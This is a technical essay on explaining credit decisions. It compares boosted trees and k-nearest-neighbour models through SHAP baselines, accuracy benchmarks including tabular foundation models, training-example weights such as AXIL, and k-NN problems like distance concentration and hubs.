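The lender could skip the Shapley values and log the tests that the applicant passed and failed. With two trees, this log is the better explanation because it has only two lines and includes the thresholds. But one of Lundberg and colleagues' models, which predicts how long hospital procedures will take, has 530 trees, each applying up to 10 tests to a case. A log of one prediction could list 5,300 tests. Lundberg and colleagues call decision paths "unhelpful" for models with many trees. Lucchese, Orlando and colleagues likewise say in *GAM Forest Explanation* that nobody can interpret a forest of that size by reading it.

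*Implementing local-explainability in Gradient Boosting Trees* (Delgado-Panadero, Hernández-Lorca and colleagues, 2024) defends the path log and suggests two ways of condensing it. The first is to combine all the tests into a single region. For the new applicant, this is an income above 3 and no more than 6 years in the job, and anyone in that region gets the same score. With hundreds of trees, the region would usually be very small and its edges fairly arbitrary. The second is to record how much the average changes at each test and add up the changes by feature, which produces another feature attribution.

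For an audit trail, the lender only needs to log the input, the model version and the attribution method, because anyone with the saved trees and the input can regenerate both the paths and the path-dependent SHAP values. The auditor doesn't need the past loans, whereas checking a neighbour search requires all of them. Lucchese and colleagues had this kind of auditor in mind, such as a certification authority that receives the forest but not the training data. But their method trains a simpler model to imitate the forest, so it is open to Rudin's objection that an imitation must sometimes be wrong.

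TreeSHAP is less open to the criticism that post-hoc explanations can misrepresent a model, because its values always add up to the real score. They are still post-hoc, because TreeSHAP calculates them by hiding features and averaging over the orders in which features can be added, which the lender's program didn't do when it scored the applicant.

### Disputes over the credit

The most practical problem is the baseline. SHAP values measure the difference from an average, and somebody has to decide whose average. Here are the interventional values for the new applicant under the two-tree model with three different sets of background loans:

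| Background | Average score | Years in job | Income | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six loans | 0.5 | −0.125 | +0.09375 | 0.46875 |
| Repaid (A, B, F) | 0.71875 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.46875 |
| Defaulted (C, D, E) | 0.28125 | 0 | +0.1875 | 0.46875 |

All three rows are correct. Compared with people who repaid, the applicant falls short only on years in the job, and the explanation leaves out income. If the comparison is with people who defaulted, the explanation leaves out years in the job instead, and nothing in it accounts for a refusal.

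The usual reply is that different baselines suit different questions, and that a rejected applicant presumably wants to be compared with people who got a loan. This seems right, but a lender could then hide an embarrassing feature by choosing a baseline group that resembles the applicant on that feature. The lender should fix the baseline before making any decisions and record it in the log.

Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose the lender's data also include monthly pay, which is income in other units. The second tree could then split on either column with the same result. TreeSHAP gives +0.09375 to whichever column that tree uses and zero to the other, so two models that make the same prediction for every applicant can have different explanations. One could also argue for crediting each column with half, +0.046875, because knowing either one tells you the other.

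Delgado-Panadero and colleagues tested their attributions on a problem like this. They took the most important feature in each of two datasets (body mass index for diabetes patients, age for concrete samples), added a rescaled copy of it, and trained models from five random starting states. They held that an explanation should reflect whatever the trees do, even if the trees are biased. An auditor checking whether a model used race needs that standard. Crediting unused but correlated features would repeat the mistake that Rudin found in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. But an attribution of zero for race wouldn't show that the model is fair, because it could use features that stand in for race.

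In ordinary letters to applicants, the lender can solve this problem by reporting income and monthly pay together as one reason, because their total is +0.09375 however one divides the credit between them.

Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Delgado-Panadero and colleagues add up the changes in the prediction along the path, which gives income +0.25 in the two-test tree, compared with +0.208 and +0.167 from the two versions of SHAP. Their method is essentially the same as an earlier one by Saabas, which Lundberg and colleagues had already criticised for favouring tests near the leaves. Suppose a lender approves only people with both a high income and long service, and that half of all applicants meet each condition independently. For someone who meets both, the prediction starts at the average of 0.25, rises to 0.5 after the first test and reaches 1 after the second. The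 rule treats the two features identically, but the path method gives 0.25 to the feature tested first and 0.5 to the other, whereas SHAP gives each 0.375.

Delgado-Panadero and colleagues say that SHAP values for boosted trees seem to lack accuracy and stability. But they describe SHAP as a local approximation of the model, which fits the general-purpose versions of SHAP better than TreeSHAP. Lundberg and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on 21 measures, and TreeSHAP did best overall. This is decent evidence, though Lundberg and colleagues chose the measures themselves, and many of the measures work by hiding features and seeing how the model's score changes. They note that one way of hiding features, replacing them with imputed values, favours methods that give credit to correlated features, so how to read these tests depends partly on one's view of the previous dispute.

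A more basic complaint is that the numbers may mean nothing to the person who gets them. *Explainable AI for Trees* illustrates its method with a mortality score of 4, broken down as 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) calls this a "black-box explanation" if the user gets only the four numbers, because nothing shows why they are right or why it makes sense to add them. The lender can answer this well for its two trees, since the −0.125 comes from a test on 6 years in the job and from four past loans, three of which went bad. Nobody could do so briefly for 530 trees. The applicant would still learn which facts counted and in which direction, and that may be enough to spot a wrong income on file.

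### How much accuracy plain k-NN gives up

Boosted trees are also right more often. This matters because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction does little for a loan applicant who would have repaid.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence in *TabArena*. They reviewed 1,053 datasets used to compare models on tables of data, and kept the 51 they judged to be realistic prediction tasks, including several on consumer credit. They rated 16 kinds of model on the Elo scale from chess. A model with a 400-point lead should win about ten times out of eleven, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost are three popular programs for boosted trees.

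| Model | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 456 | 607 | 684 |
| Linear model | 856 | 882 | 919 |
| XGBoost | 1,229 | 1,409 | 1,446 |
| LightGBM | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 |
| CatBoost | 1,432 | 1,475 | 1,489 |

The three k-NN entries came last out of 44, behind even the linear models. The best k-NN entry scored 848 points below the best LightGBM entry, which implies odds of about 130 to 1 against k-NN beating LightGBM on a given dataset. Erickson and colleagues also measured how much each model's error would have to fall to match the best model on each dataset. The average was 45% for the best k-NN entry and 8% for the best LightGBM entry.

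Some of this gap may come from the scoring. For two-class problems, the benchmark measures how well a model ranks cases from least to most likely, and a vote among three neighbours can produce only four different scores. The gap in right-or-wrong accuracy could be smaller but would probably not vanish, and a lender can easily measure it on its own loans. These results are also for plain k-NN, and neighbour methods that learn their distance come close to boosted trees on the same benchmark.

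The models in the last column of the table are harder to explain, because each combines many versions of a model. TreeSHAP can still explain a weighted sum of boosted models, since the attributions add up in the same way as the scores. But a lender that wants a single model to save and rerun might prefer CatBoost, which does almost as well with its default settings.

Accuracy can also affect the quality of the reasons. Lundberg and colleagues took real medical records and simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the effect of body mass index more curved, a linear model gave more and more weight to irrelevant features, while boosted trees continued to rely on the two relevant ones. Plain k-NN would probably do badly on this test, because its distance counts every feature whether or not it matters.

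### Trees are no longer the most accurate

The accuracy argument for boosted trees has since weakened, because tabular foundation models have overtaken them. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic. It predicts by taking the user's training cases and the new case together as input, with no further training.

*TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass through its model beat every other single model on TabArena, including tuned and combined ones. In a copy of the leaderboard from June 2026, Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* gives TabPFN-3 a rating of 1,673, LightGBM 1,433, CatBoost 1,417 and XGBoost 1,375. Ratings depend on which models are being compared, so these shouldn't be compared with the 2025 figures. TabPFN-3's lead over LightGBM implies that it beats LightGBM about four times out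 of five.

By November it was itself well behind the leaders. *TabAbax* (2026) puts it at 1,626 and its successor, TabPFN-3.5, at 1,859. According to *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), the top two are now Kumo Tabular at 1,962 and LimiX-2 at 1,952, and the best tuned and combined trees are more than 300 points below even the smallest Kumo model.

TabArena covers small and medium-sized datasets and splits them at random into training and test cases. *Beyond IID* (2026) looked at harder conditions, with 142 datasets of up to a million training rows. Foundation models were competitive or better up to 100,000 rows. Tuned trees and conventional neural networks still did better on larger datasets and on grouped data, where the model has to make predictions for a group it has never seen, such as a new hospital or country. Several of the researchers also develop foundation models, so they had no obvious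 motive to find this.

Grinsztajn and colleagues report that TabPFN-3 beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours on datasets of up to a million rows, but *Beyond IID* found that the same model fell far behind on large data. The choice of datasets probably explains much of the difference. Neither paper tested Kumo Tabular or LimiX-2.

A lender with a million past loans therefore still has some reason to expect boosted trees to be competitive, but one with 20,000 would probably get better predictions from a foundation model. Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark* compared models at their default settings on 19 datasets of up to 48,800 rows, and no boosted-tree program came first on any dataset. Tuning would have helped the trees somewhat. The trees were still faster. LightGBM took half a second on ordinary processors to train and predict on one split of the data, while Kumo Tabular took 7.6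 seconds and LimiX-2 took 112, both on a high-end graphics chip.

Feature attributions aren't unique to trees either. Grinsztajn and colleagues report computing SHAP values up to 120 times faster than before. But TreeSHAP's shortcut to exact values relies on the structure of trees, which neural networks lack. On small or medium-sized data, someone who cares only about accuracy now has little reason to stop at boosted trees. The stronger reason to keep them is that they are far more accurate than plain k-NN and still give exact, repeatable attributions, from a model that needs little storage and little compute to rerun.

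## The view that boosted trees can be traced to examples too

Some people think the contrast between the two models is exaggerated. Each leaf value in a boosted model is an average over past cases, so anyone who keeps the training data can work out which cases contributed to a prediction.

*Supervised Similarity for High-Yield Corporate Bonds with Quantum Cognition Machine Learning* (2025) describes any model built from trees, including boosted trees, as a nearest-neighbour model that predicts a weighted average of the training labels, with weights that depend on the new case. That description is close to the truth for boosted trees trained with squared error, but most boosted classifiers use a different measure of error.

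### Counting shared leaves

The simplest way to find related cases is to count how often the trees put two cases in the same leaf:

$$s(x, x') = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} 1\big(\ell_t(x) = \ell_t(x')\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of trees and $\ell_t(x)$ is the leaf that case $x$ reaches in tree $t$. The new applicant shares a leaf with A, C, D and E in the first tree and with A, B, C and F in the second. A and C therefore have a similarity of 1, and the other four have 0.5. Two cases that share every leaf must get the same score, which is why A, C and the new applicant all scored 0.46875.

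Tan, Hooker and Wells (2016), in *Tree Space Prototypes*, used this measure with random forests, which average many separately trained trees. They liked it because training picks splits that help predict the label. Two cases can differ a lot on a feature the trees don't use and still count as similar, but a small difference on an important feature may separate them.

Tan and colleagues used the similarities to pick prototypes, a few training cases that represent each class, and tested them by giving each new case the class of its nearest prototype. Six prototypes classified 93% of iris flowers correctly. On a diabetes dataset, eight prototypes reached 70%, against 76% for a rival method that kept all 461 training cases. On samples of glass, their method reached at most 47%, while a rival using the same similarity measure reached 70% by keeping 119 of the 128 training cases. The similarity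 measure seems to have been useful, but a handful of cases often couldn't represent the rest.

That work summarises a whole dataset, whereas *LeafSim* (Chizzali, 2022) uses the shared-leaf measure to explain single predictions. Its example is a boosted model of used-car prices, trained on a dataset of about 100,000 cars, which valued one BMW at about £31,000. SHAP values explained this price relative to the average car, at £16,000, with the 3-litre engine accounting for about £12,500 of the difference. Chizzali doubted that a car dealer would know what the average car was. LeafSim listed the ten past sales that most often shared a leaf with the BMW. These were similar cars that had sold for about the predicted price.

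The list was perhaps more useful when the model was wrong. Electric cars were rare in the data, and even the best matches for one shared fewer than half their leaves with it and differed in brand, model and fuel. A dealer seeing that list would have good reason to distrust the price.

But a high similarity doesn't show how much a past case contributed to the prediction. The measure counts every tree equally, although some trees change the score far more than others, and Chizzali concedes that this may not be the most faithful approach. Aumon, Wolf and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels* that a later version of tree space prototypes, designed for boosted models, weights each tree by its contribution. Even this weighted measure doesn't account for how later trees depend on earlier ones.

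### Estimating influence

Another approach is to ask how the prediction would change if a training case were missing. Leave-one-out tests this directly by removing one case, retraining the model and comparing the results. This is slow with many cases, so researchers have looked for faster methods.

*TREX* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) fits a second model to imitate the boosted one. The second model measures the similarity of two cases by how the boosted trees process them, and its score for a new case is a weighted sum over the training cases. The score can therefore be split into contributions from training cases that support the predicted label and from those that count against it.

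Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, propose as an axiom that the amounts credited to training cases should add up to the model's prediction. TREX's amounts add up to the prediction of a second model that imitates the boosted trees, so TREX is open to Rudin's objection to separate explanation models.

(Brophy and Lowd also checked whether boosted trees were worth explaining at all. On four datasets, k-NN was between 0.8 and 6.6 percentage points less accurate. The gap in plain accuracy is less dramatic than the TabArena ratings suggest, but it doesn't disappear.)

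LeafInfluence, which Sharchilev and colleagues published in 2018, works on the boosted model itself. It estimates how the error on a chosen case would change if one training case counted for slightly more. Giving A more weight in the first tree changes a leaf value, which changes the residuals of every case in that leaf, which changes the leaves of the second tree, and so on through the later trees. Tracking these changes made LeafInfluence slower than retraining the model without each case in turn.

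*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) proposed BoostIn, which ignores how a change in one tree affects later trees. For every tree in which the training case and the new case share a leaf, BoostIn estimates how the training case moved that leaf's value and how this affected the error on the new case. It then adds up the effects. Ignoring the effects on later trees made BoostIn more than 10,000 times faster than LeafInfluence.

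Brophy and colleagues ranked the training cases with each method, removed or relabelled the top ones, retrained the model and measured how much worse its predictions became. Across 22 datasets and four boosting programs, BoostIn was best or tied for best in most tests.

Leave-one-out did surprisingly badly, often only slightly better than a random ranking. It reliably found the most influential case, but on average, removing its top two cases had less effect than removing only the first. Brophy and colleagues traced this to the way removing even one case can alter the trees' splits. Most of the methods that did better assume the splits stay fixed.

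BoostIn, LeafInfluence and the version of TREX used in these tests all measure effects on error. The error on a new applicant depends on whether they repay, which the lender doesn't know yet. The lender would have to assume an outcome and explain the decision relative to that assumption.

### The exact weights

With squared error, there is no need to estimate. Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, whose current version dates from 2026, start from the observation that once the splits are chosen, training consists only of averaging, subtracting, scaling and adding. The final score is therefore a weighted sum of the training labels:

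$$\hat{y} = k_1 y_1 + k_2 y_2 + \dots + k_N y_N$$

Each $k_j$ is a training-example weight, the number that multiplies training label $j$. If the trees stay the same and label $j$ goes up by 1, the score changes by exactly $k_j$.

To find the weights, let $K_t$ be a table with one row and one column for each training case. Row $i$ holds the weights behind case $i$'s score after $t$ trees. Every case starts from the mean label, so every entry of $K_0$ is $1/N$. Each tree then updates the table:

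$$K_t = K_{t-1} + \lambda W_t (I - K_{t-1})$$

Here $\lambda$ is the learning rate, written $\nu$ in the earlier formula for boosting. $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the labels unchanged, so $I - K_{t-1}$ turns the labels into residuals. $W_t$ replaces each residual with the average for its leaf in tree $t$. The formula is the ordinary boosting procedure, except that it also tracks how much each training label contributes to each prediction.

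The same arithmetic works for a new case. The new applicant starts with a weight of 1/6 on each of the six loans.

In the first tree, the applicant shares a leaf with A, C, D and E, so the tree adds half the average residual of those four loans to the prediction. Each residual is a label minus the mean of all six labels. The weight on each of the four loans' labels therefore rises by 0.5 × (1/4 − 1/6) = 0.0417, while the weights on B's and F's labels each fall by 0.5 × 1/6 = 0.0833.

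In the second tree, the applicant shares a leaf with A, B, C and F. The label of each has a weight of one quarter in the leaf's average, but the tree averages residuals, which are the labels minus the first-round scores. Those scores depend on all six labels, so D and E lose weight in the second tree even though they aren't in the leaf.

| Applicant | Outcome | Weight at start | After tree 1 | After tree 2 | Share of k-NN vote |
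|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | repaid | 0.1667 | 0.2083 | 0.2604 | 0.3333 |
| B | repaid | 0.1667 | 0.0833 | 0.1042 | 0.3333 |
| C | defaulted | 0.1667 | 0.2083 | 0.2604 | 0.3333 |
| D | defaulted | 0.1667 | 0.2083 | 0.1354 | 0 |
| E | defaulted | 0.1667 | 0.2083 | 0.1354 | 0 |
| F | repaid | 0.1667 | 0.0833 | 0.1042 | 0 |

The final weights add up to 1. The repaid loans have label 1, and their weights (rounded to 0.2604, 0.1042 and 0.1042) add up to exactly the boosted score, 0.46875. The defaulted loans hold the other 0.53125. One can therefore read the boosted prediction as a vote of 53% to 47% for "defaulted". This is the strongest argument that boosted trees and k-NN aren't so different.

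The two methods use quite different sets of loans, though. Every loan counts in the boosted prediction, while k-NN uses three. B is the second-nearest neighbour but gets one of the two smallest weights, because B's 7 years in the job fall on the other side of the first tree's test. F is much farther away but gets the same weight as B, because neither tree separates the two.

An applicant should see the weights, not the weights multiplied by the labels. Defaults have label 0, so C would contribute nothing to the sum even though it has as much weight as A. If the lender had coded defaults as 1, A would contribute nothing instead.

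### Getting the weights without the whole table

The full table is impractical for large datasets. With a million training cases it has a trillion entries, which take up 8 terabytes, and the lender needs only one row. Geertsema and Lu's main contribution is a way to compute that row directly by going through the trees in reverse order:

$$p_t = \lambda c_t + p_{t+1} - \lambda W_t\, p_{t+1}$$

The list $p_t$ has one number per training case, and every number starts at zero. The calculation works backwards from the last tree to the first. The list $c_t$ contains $1/n$ for each of the $n$ training cases that share the new case's leaf in tree $t$, and 0 for the rest. After processing the first tree, the calculation divides the amount needed to bring the total to 1 equally among all the training cases.

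For the new applicant, the pass goes as follows:

1. Tree 2 gives half of 1/4, or 0.125, to each of A, B, C and F.
2. Tree 1 averages those numbers within its own leaves. The average is 0.0625 for A, C, D and E, and 0.125 for B and F. Subtracting half of each average leaves 0.09375 for A and C, −0.03125 for D and E, and 0.0625 for B and F.
3. Tree 1 then adds 0.125 to each loan in the applicant's leaf. A and C now have 0.21875, D and E have 0.09375, and B and F still have 0.0625.
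4. These add up to 0.75. The missing 0.25 is shared equally, which adds 0.0417 to each loan and gives the weights in the table.

The time needed to compute the weights is proportional to the number of trees times the number of training cases. With 100 trees and a million cases, Geertsema and Lu computed the weights for 10 predictions in 11.8 seconds. With ten million cases, this took about two minutes.

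For an audit trail, the lender would need to keep the labels, the learning rate, and a record of which leaf each past loan reached in each tree. An auditor could then recompute the weights without the past applicants' incomes or job histories, but would still need those features to check that the leaf records are right.

### How the weights did in tests

Geertsema and Lu compared their weights with the other methods on 20 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. In the first test, they changed one training label at a time, held the trees fixed, and correlated the score changes each method predicted with the actual changes. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement up to scale.

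| Test | AXIL | BoostIn | TREX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the true change, trees fixed | 1.000 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Datasets where it was best or statistically tied for best after retraining | 18 | 11 | 9 |
| Datasets where it was clearly best after retraining | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The perfect correlation was guaranteed, as Geertsema and Lu acknowledge, because AXIL weights are defined as this sensitivity. BoostIn estimates something else, so its low score doesn't mean it's a bad measure of influence. But the result does show that neither BoostIn nor TREX can substitute for the exact weights. TREX's correlation with them ranged from 0.13 to 0.98, depending on the dataset.

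The second test was fairer. It removed the 0.1% to 2% of training cases that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how far the prediction moved. AXIL had the highest average change on 14 of the 20 datasets, although many of the margins were small enough to be chance. On data about Titanic passengers, removing AXIL's top cases moved predictions by 14.0 on average, compared with 9.8 for TREX. This is decent evidence that the weights pick out cases that matter, since they weren't designed to predict the effects of retraining. However, Geertsema and Lu measured the size of the change in the prediction, which suits AXIL better than the error measure Brophy and colleagues used.

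### Labels also choose the splits

The main weakness of the exact weights is the assumption that the trees stay fixed. The training labels in a boosted model determine both the leaf values and where the trees split, but the weights account only for the labels' effect on the leaf values.

With only six loans, we can check how much this matters by reversing one label at a time. In the next table, the third column gives the score updated using the weights, and the last column gives the score after retraining both trees from the start.

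| Reversed label | Weight | New score, trees fixed | New score, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, to defaulted | 0.2604 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| B, to defaulted | 0.1042 | 0.365 | 0.333 |
| C, to repaid | 0.2604 | 0.729 | 0.917 |
| D, to repaid | 0.1354 | 0.604 | 0.667 |
| E, to repaid | 0.1354 | 0.604 | 0.667 |
| F, to defaulted | 0.1042 | 0.365 | 0.521 |

In the first five rows, the weights give the right prediction and a rough score. If the lender discovers that it mislabelled E, it can quickly see that the refusal is in doubt, and retraining confirms this.

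The weights do much worse in the last row. Changing F's repayment to a default lowers the applicant's score to 0.365 with fixed trees, as expected, but when the lender retrains, the score rises to 0.521 and the applicant gets the loan. Without F's repayment, long service no longer looks like the best sign of a good borrower, so both trees split on income instead. One separates the low incomes and the other the high ones, which leaves the new applicant with A and B, who repaid.

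An applicant who asks "would I have got the loan if F had defaulted?" would therefore get the wrong answer from the weights. This model is unusually unstable because it has only six loans and two trees, and reversing one label would normally matter less in a large dataset. But Brophy and colleagues found that deleting a single training example changed the trees in real models too. A careful auditor would use the weights to find suspicious cases, then retrain the model to check them.

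k-NN doesn't have this problem as long as its distance function isn't fitted to the labels, because reversing a label then leaves the list of neighbours alone.

### Negative weights

Unlike a k-NN vote, a training example's weight can be negative. If the lender had used a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.5, the two trees would have made the same splits. The prediction for an applicant with B's income and years in the job would have had weights of 0.125 each on A and C, 0.5 each on B and F, and −0.125 each on D and E.

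D defaulted, and D's negative weight means that, with the trees fixed, this applicant's score would have been lower if D had repaid. This happens because the first tree gives A and C scores that depend partly on D's label, and the second tree corrects those scores and applies part of the correction to everyone in its leaf. It is hard to call D a similar past applicant when D's repayment would have lowered this applicant's score. Aumon and colleagues argue that AXIL weights are better read as measures of influence than of similarity, and this seems right. The negative weights also undermine the description of boosted trees as nearest-neighbour models, because a weighted sum with negative weights isn't an average. B's score in this model, for example, would be 1.125, which is higher than any of the labels.

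### Most boosted classifiers don't qualify

For the lender, the most serious limit is that the exact weights don't generally exist for two-class boosted models trained with log-loss, the normal measure of error for classification, as Geertsema and Lu prove.

With log loss, a boosted model's score is not a weighted sum of the labels even before the first tree. The model starts from the log-odds, which for $m$ repaid loans out of six is $\log(m/(6-m))$. This depends only on how many loans were repaid, not on which ones, so in a weighted sum all six weights would have to be equal, and each extra repaid loan would raise the starting score by the same amount. But going from one repaid loan to two raises it by 0.92, and from two to three by only 0.69.

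Later trees could restore an exact weighted sum only by cancelling this unevenness perfectly, and there is no reason to expect that. They usually make it worse, because each new residual depends on a probability that the model calculates with another curved function.

The lender's example gives exact weights because it uses squared error. A real lender could train on squared error too, but its scores could fall below 0 or above 1, and it would need to check whether accuracy suffered. With another loss, it would have to use an approximate method. All 20 of Geertsema and Lu's datasets were regression tasks, so their results don't show how well any such approximation works for log-loss classifiers.

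Some smaller restrictions also apply. Many boosted models train each tree on a random sample of the cases (row subsampling). The exact weights still exist, but computing them requires knowing which cases each tree used. LightGBM doesn't make that information available, so Geertsema and Lu turned subsampling off. A lender that wants the weights would have to do the same or use software that records the samples. Exact weights don't exist under some ways of shrinking leaf values, such as L1 regularisation, which sets small values to exactly zero.

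### Too many cases to read

Even if the lender trains on squared error and records everything, it still has to show somebody the result. The model starts from the mean label, which gives every training case an initial weight of $1/N$, so a model trained on a million loans will normally produce close to a million nonzero weights.

Random forests give the best evidence on this problem, because their exact weights are simpler than those of boosted trees. A forest averages its trees, so a training case's weight is its average share of the leaves that the new case reaches. The weights are never negative, and they exist for both classification and regression. *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities* (Rosaler, Vamvourellis and Desai, 2023) recommends using them alongside SHAP values, to show both which features and which past cases mattered.

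Boström (2023), in *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, counted how many training cases a forest uses for each prediction. With 500 trees, it used an average of 137.5 cases to predict a property of chemical compounds, from a dataset of 4,200 compounds, and 5,846.9 to recognise a handwritten digit, from a dataset of 70,000 images. Boström points out that reading hundreds of cases may be as hard as reading hundreds of paths through trees.

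Using fewer trees shortens the list of cases behind each prediction. When Boström turned the chemical task into a two-class problem, 100 trees used about 566 cases per prediction and 1,500 trees used about 2,050, with almost no difference in accuracy. But even 566 cases are far too many to list in a letter to an applicant.

Boström's solution changes the prediction. The forest ranks the training cases by weight, keeps only the top few, rescales their weights to add up to 1, and predicts from those alone. On the chemical data, 15 to 20 cases were enough to match the full forest. On the digits, 10 cases gave 97.4% accuracy, slightly better than the 97.2% from using them all.

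The short list is then a complete explanation, because the model used no other cases to compute the answer. In one example, a forest limited to five images mistook a 7 for a 2. Anyone could look at those images and judge whether the resemblance was convincing.

This is a good result, but it doesn't carry over easily to boosted trees. Boström tested only forests, and rescaling is awkward when some weights are negative. The lender's model also shows how much the score can change when the list is cut. Its two largest weights belong to A, who repaid, and C, who defaulted. Keeping only those two would give a score of exactly 0.5, which is the threshold. Keeping the top four would add D and E, lower the score to 0.329, and leave B out of the explanation.

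Shortening the list of cases also changes the model. A forest that predicts from only its 10 highest-weighted cases is effectively a weighted k-NN classifier that uses trees to choose the neighbours. Its log can be as short and exact as the lender's neighbour log, but an auditor who wants to know why those 10 cases ranked highest has to examine the 500 trees.

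## The view that a list of neighbours explains too little

Boström had to cut a forest's list of cases to about ten so that people could read it. Sceptics doubt that even ten cases, or the lender's three, explain much, because the list doesn't show which features mattered.

In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) call the usual view that k-NN explains itself "overly simplistic". They accept that a list of neighbours shows which training cases determined a prediction, but think it impractical when each case has hundreds or thousands of features. With 500 features and three neighbours, a refused applicant would have to compare their own 500 values with 1,500 others.

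### Cases that are hard to read

Whether k-NN counts as transparent depends on the criterion. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person could work through the whole computation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. The lender's model meets both criteria. With a million loans and 20 features, k-NN falls further short of simulatability than a boosted model with 300 tests, because the search measures the distance to every stored loan, though a person could still check the vote. Decomposability depends on the features, and Lipton notes that heavily engineered or anonymous ones fail this criterion.

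The kind of data matters as well as the number of features. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives the example of a k-NN-like classifier for images and says that showing the k similar images fully explains a prediction. People can take in a handwritten digit of 784 pixels at a glance, but not a row of 784 blood-test results, so the objection is strongest for tables with many columns.

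Even with two features, the list doesn't show whether the applicant would have been refused with a lower income. The lender could add a column to the log that splits each squared distance by feature, but that would only show why C ranks behind B. All of C's 9 comes from income, and all of B's 4 comes from years in the job.

A large k makes the list longer, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) warns that a very high k stops people from simulating the model. Showing only the nearest few voters shortens the list, but *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) points out that their majority can contradict the prediction. This happens with the six loans when k = 5 and E comes before F, because the prediction is then "defaulted" but the three nearest cases favour "repaid". *Wrapper Boxes* suggests showing the nearest cases whose majority matches the prediction, here A, C and D. That list is easier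 to follow, but it leaves out B, the second-nearest case, which the applicant would want to know about.

### When every case is about equally far away

Having many features also weakens the claim that the neighbours are especially similar to the case being predicted. As the number of features grows, the nearest and farthest cases tend to be nearly the same distance from the new case, an effect known as distance concentration.

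Suppose the lender has 1,000 past applicants whose features are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the new applicant has a 5 on every feature. The typical distances are roughly these:

| Number of features | Nearest past applicant | Farthest past applicant | Farthest divided by nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 6.9 | 44 |
| 100 | 24.5 | 33 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 95 | 1.1 |

Each feature adds a squared difference to a total, and the distance between two points is the square root of that total. With more features, the average total grows in proportion to the number of features, but the random variation around it grows only with the square root of that number, because high and low differences partly cancel out. As a result, the gap between the nearest and farthest points stays at around 7 or 8 while the distances keep growing.

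This makes the neighbour log fragile. With 1,000 features, the third and fourth nearest applicants would typically both be nearly 88 away from the new applicant, and their distances would differ by about 0.14. If the third matched the new applicant exactly on one feature, and the lender then corrected that feature by 5 points, the two would swap places, so one of the three votes would depend on a single entry out of 1,000. The log would record the vote correctly, but it would be hard to argue that the third applicant resembled the new one and the fourth didn't.

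Real features are rarely independent. Income, monthly pay and credit limit tend to rise and fall together, so a table with 100 columns may behave more like one with 10. The lender can check this by comparing the nearest distances in its logs with the average distance to all stored cases.

### Cases that turn up everywhere

Some cases also appear in far more lists than others. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) studied this by counting how many other cases have a given case among their k nearest neighbours. This count, called the case's k-occurrences, always averages k across all cases. A hub has a count much higher than k, and an antihub has a count of zero.

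With k = 3, A and B are each among the three nearest neighbours of all five other past applicants, while E is a neighbour only of D. If the lender tested its model by classifying each past applicant from the other five, A and B would vote on all three defaulters, and the model would wrongly predict "repaid" for each. Some cases are bound to appear in most lists when there are only six loans, but the same thing can happen in a large dataset with many features.

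*A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) attributes hubs to a bias in Euclidean distance, under which the cases closest to the average of the data tend to be neighbours of many others. These cases are slightly closer to all the others, and a slight advantage is enough when all the distances are nearly equal. In the example with 1,000 features, if new applicants come from the same population as the past ones, the past applicant closest to the average would appear in about 5% of all lists of three, compared with 0.3% for a past applicant picked at random. The one farthest from the average would almost never appear.

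If the lender makes 10,000 decisions a year, that hub counts towards about 500 of them, so one wrong label could affect hundreds of people. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes software for measuring and reducing the problem, says that hubs can spread their class labels too widely and are known to cause odd music recommendations. For an applicant, a hub is weak evidence of similarity, because the lender would cite the same past case to many people who have little in common.

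Neighbour logs at least make hubs easy to find, since an auditor can count how often each case voted. *GICDM* (2026) describes two summary measures: the average count among the top 1% of cases, divided by k, and the share of cases that are antihubs. Both rise with the number of features when the data follow a standard bell curve.

How much of a problem hubs cause also depends on the similarity measure. In *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021), hubs became a problem for the Gaussian kernel, a common measure, as the number of features rose, but much less so for the isolation kernel. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) found that hubs can also be useful because they speed up the kind of graph search that HNSW relies on. A search can pass through them to reach most of the data quickly.

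### Reasons stated as features

Barceló and colleagues propose explaining k-NN predictions by features instead, with two kinds of explanation that have exact definitions. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix the predicted label whatever the other features are. Formally, a set $X$ is a sufficient reason for the prediction on $x$ if

$$f(y) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } y \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on all features in } X$$

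The full set of features is always a sufficient reason, so only small sets are informative. The other kind of explanation is the counterfactual, which here means any input $y$ with $f(y) \neq f(x)$. Counterfactuals closer to $x$ are better.

The applicant's 5 years in the job are a sufficient reason on their own for the lender's boosted model to predict "defaulted". The score is 0.46875 if the applicant's income is above 3 and 0.1875 if it isn't, and both are below 0.5.

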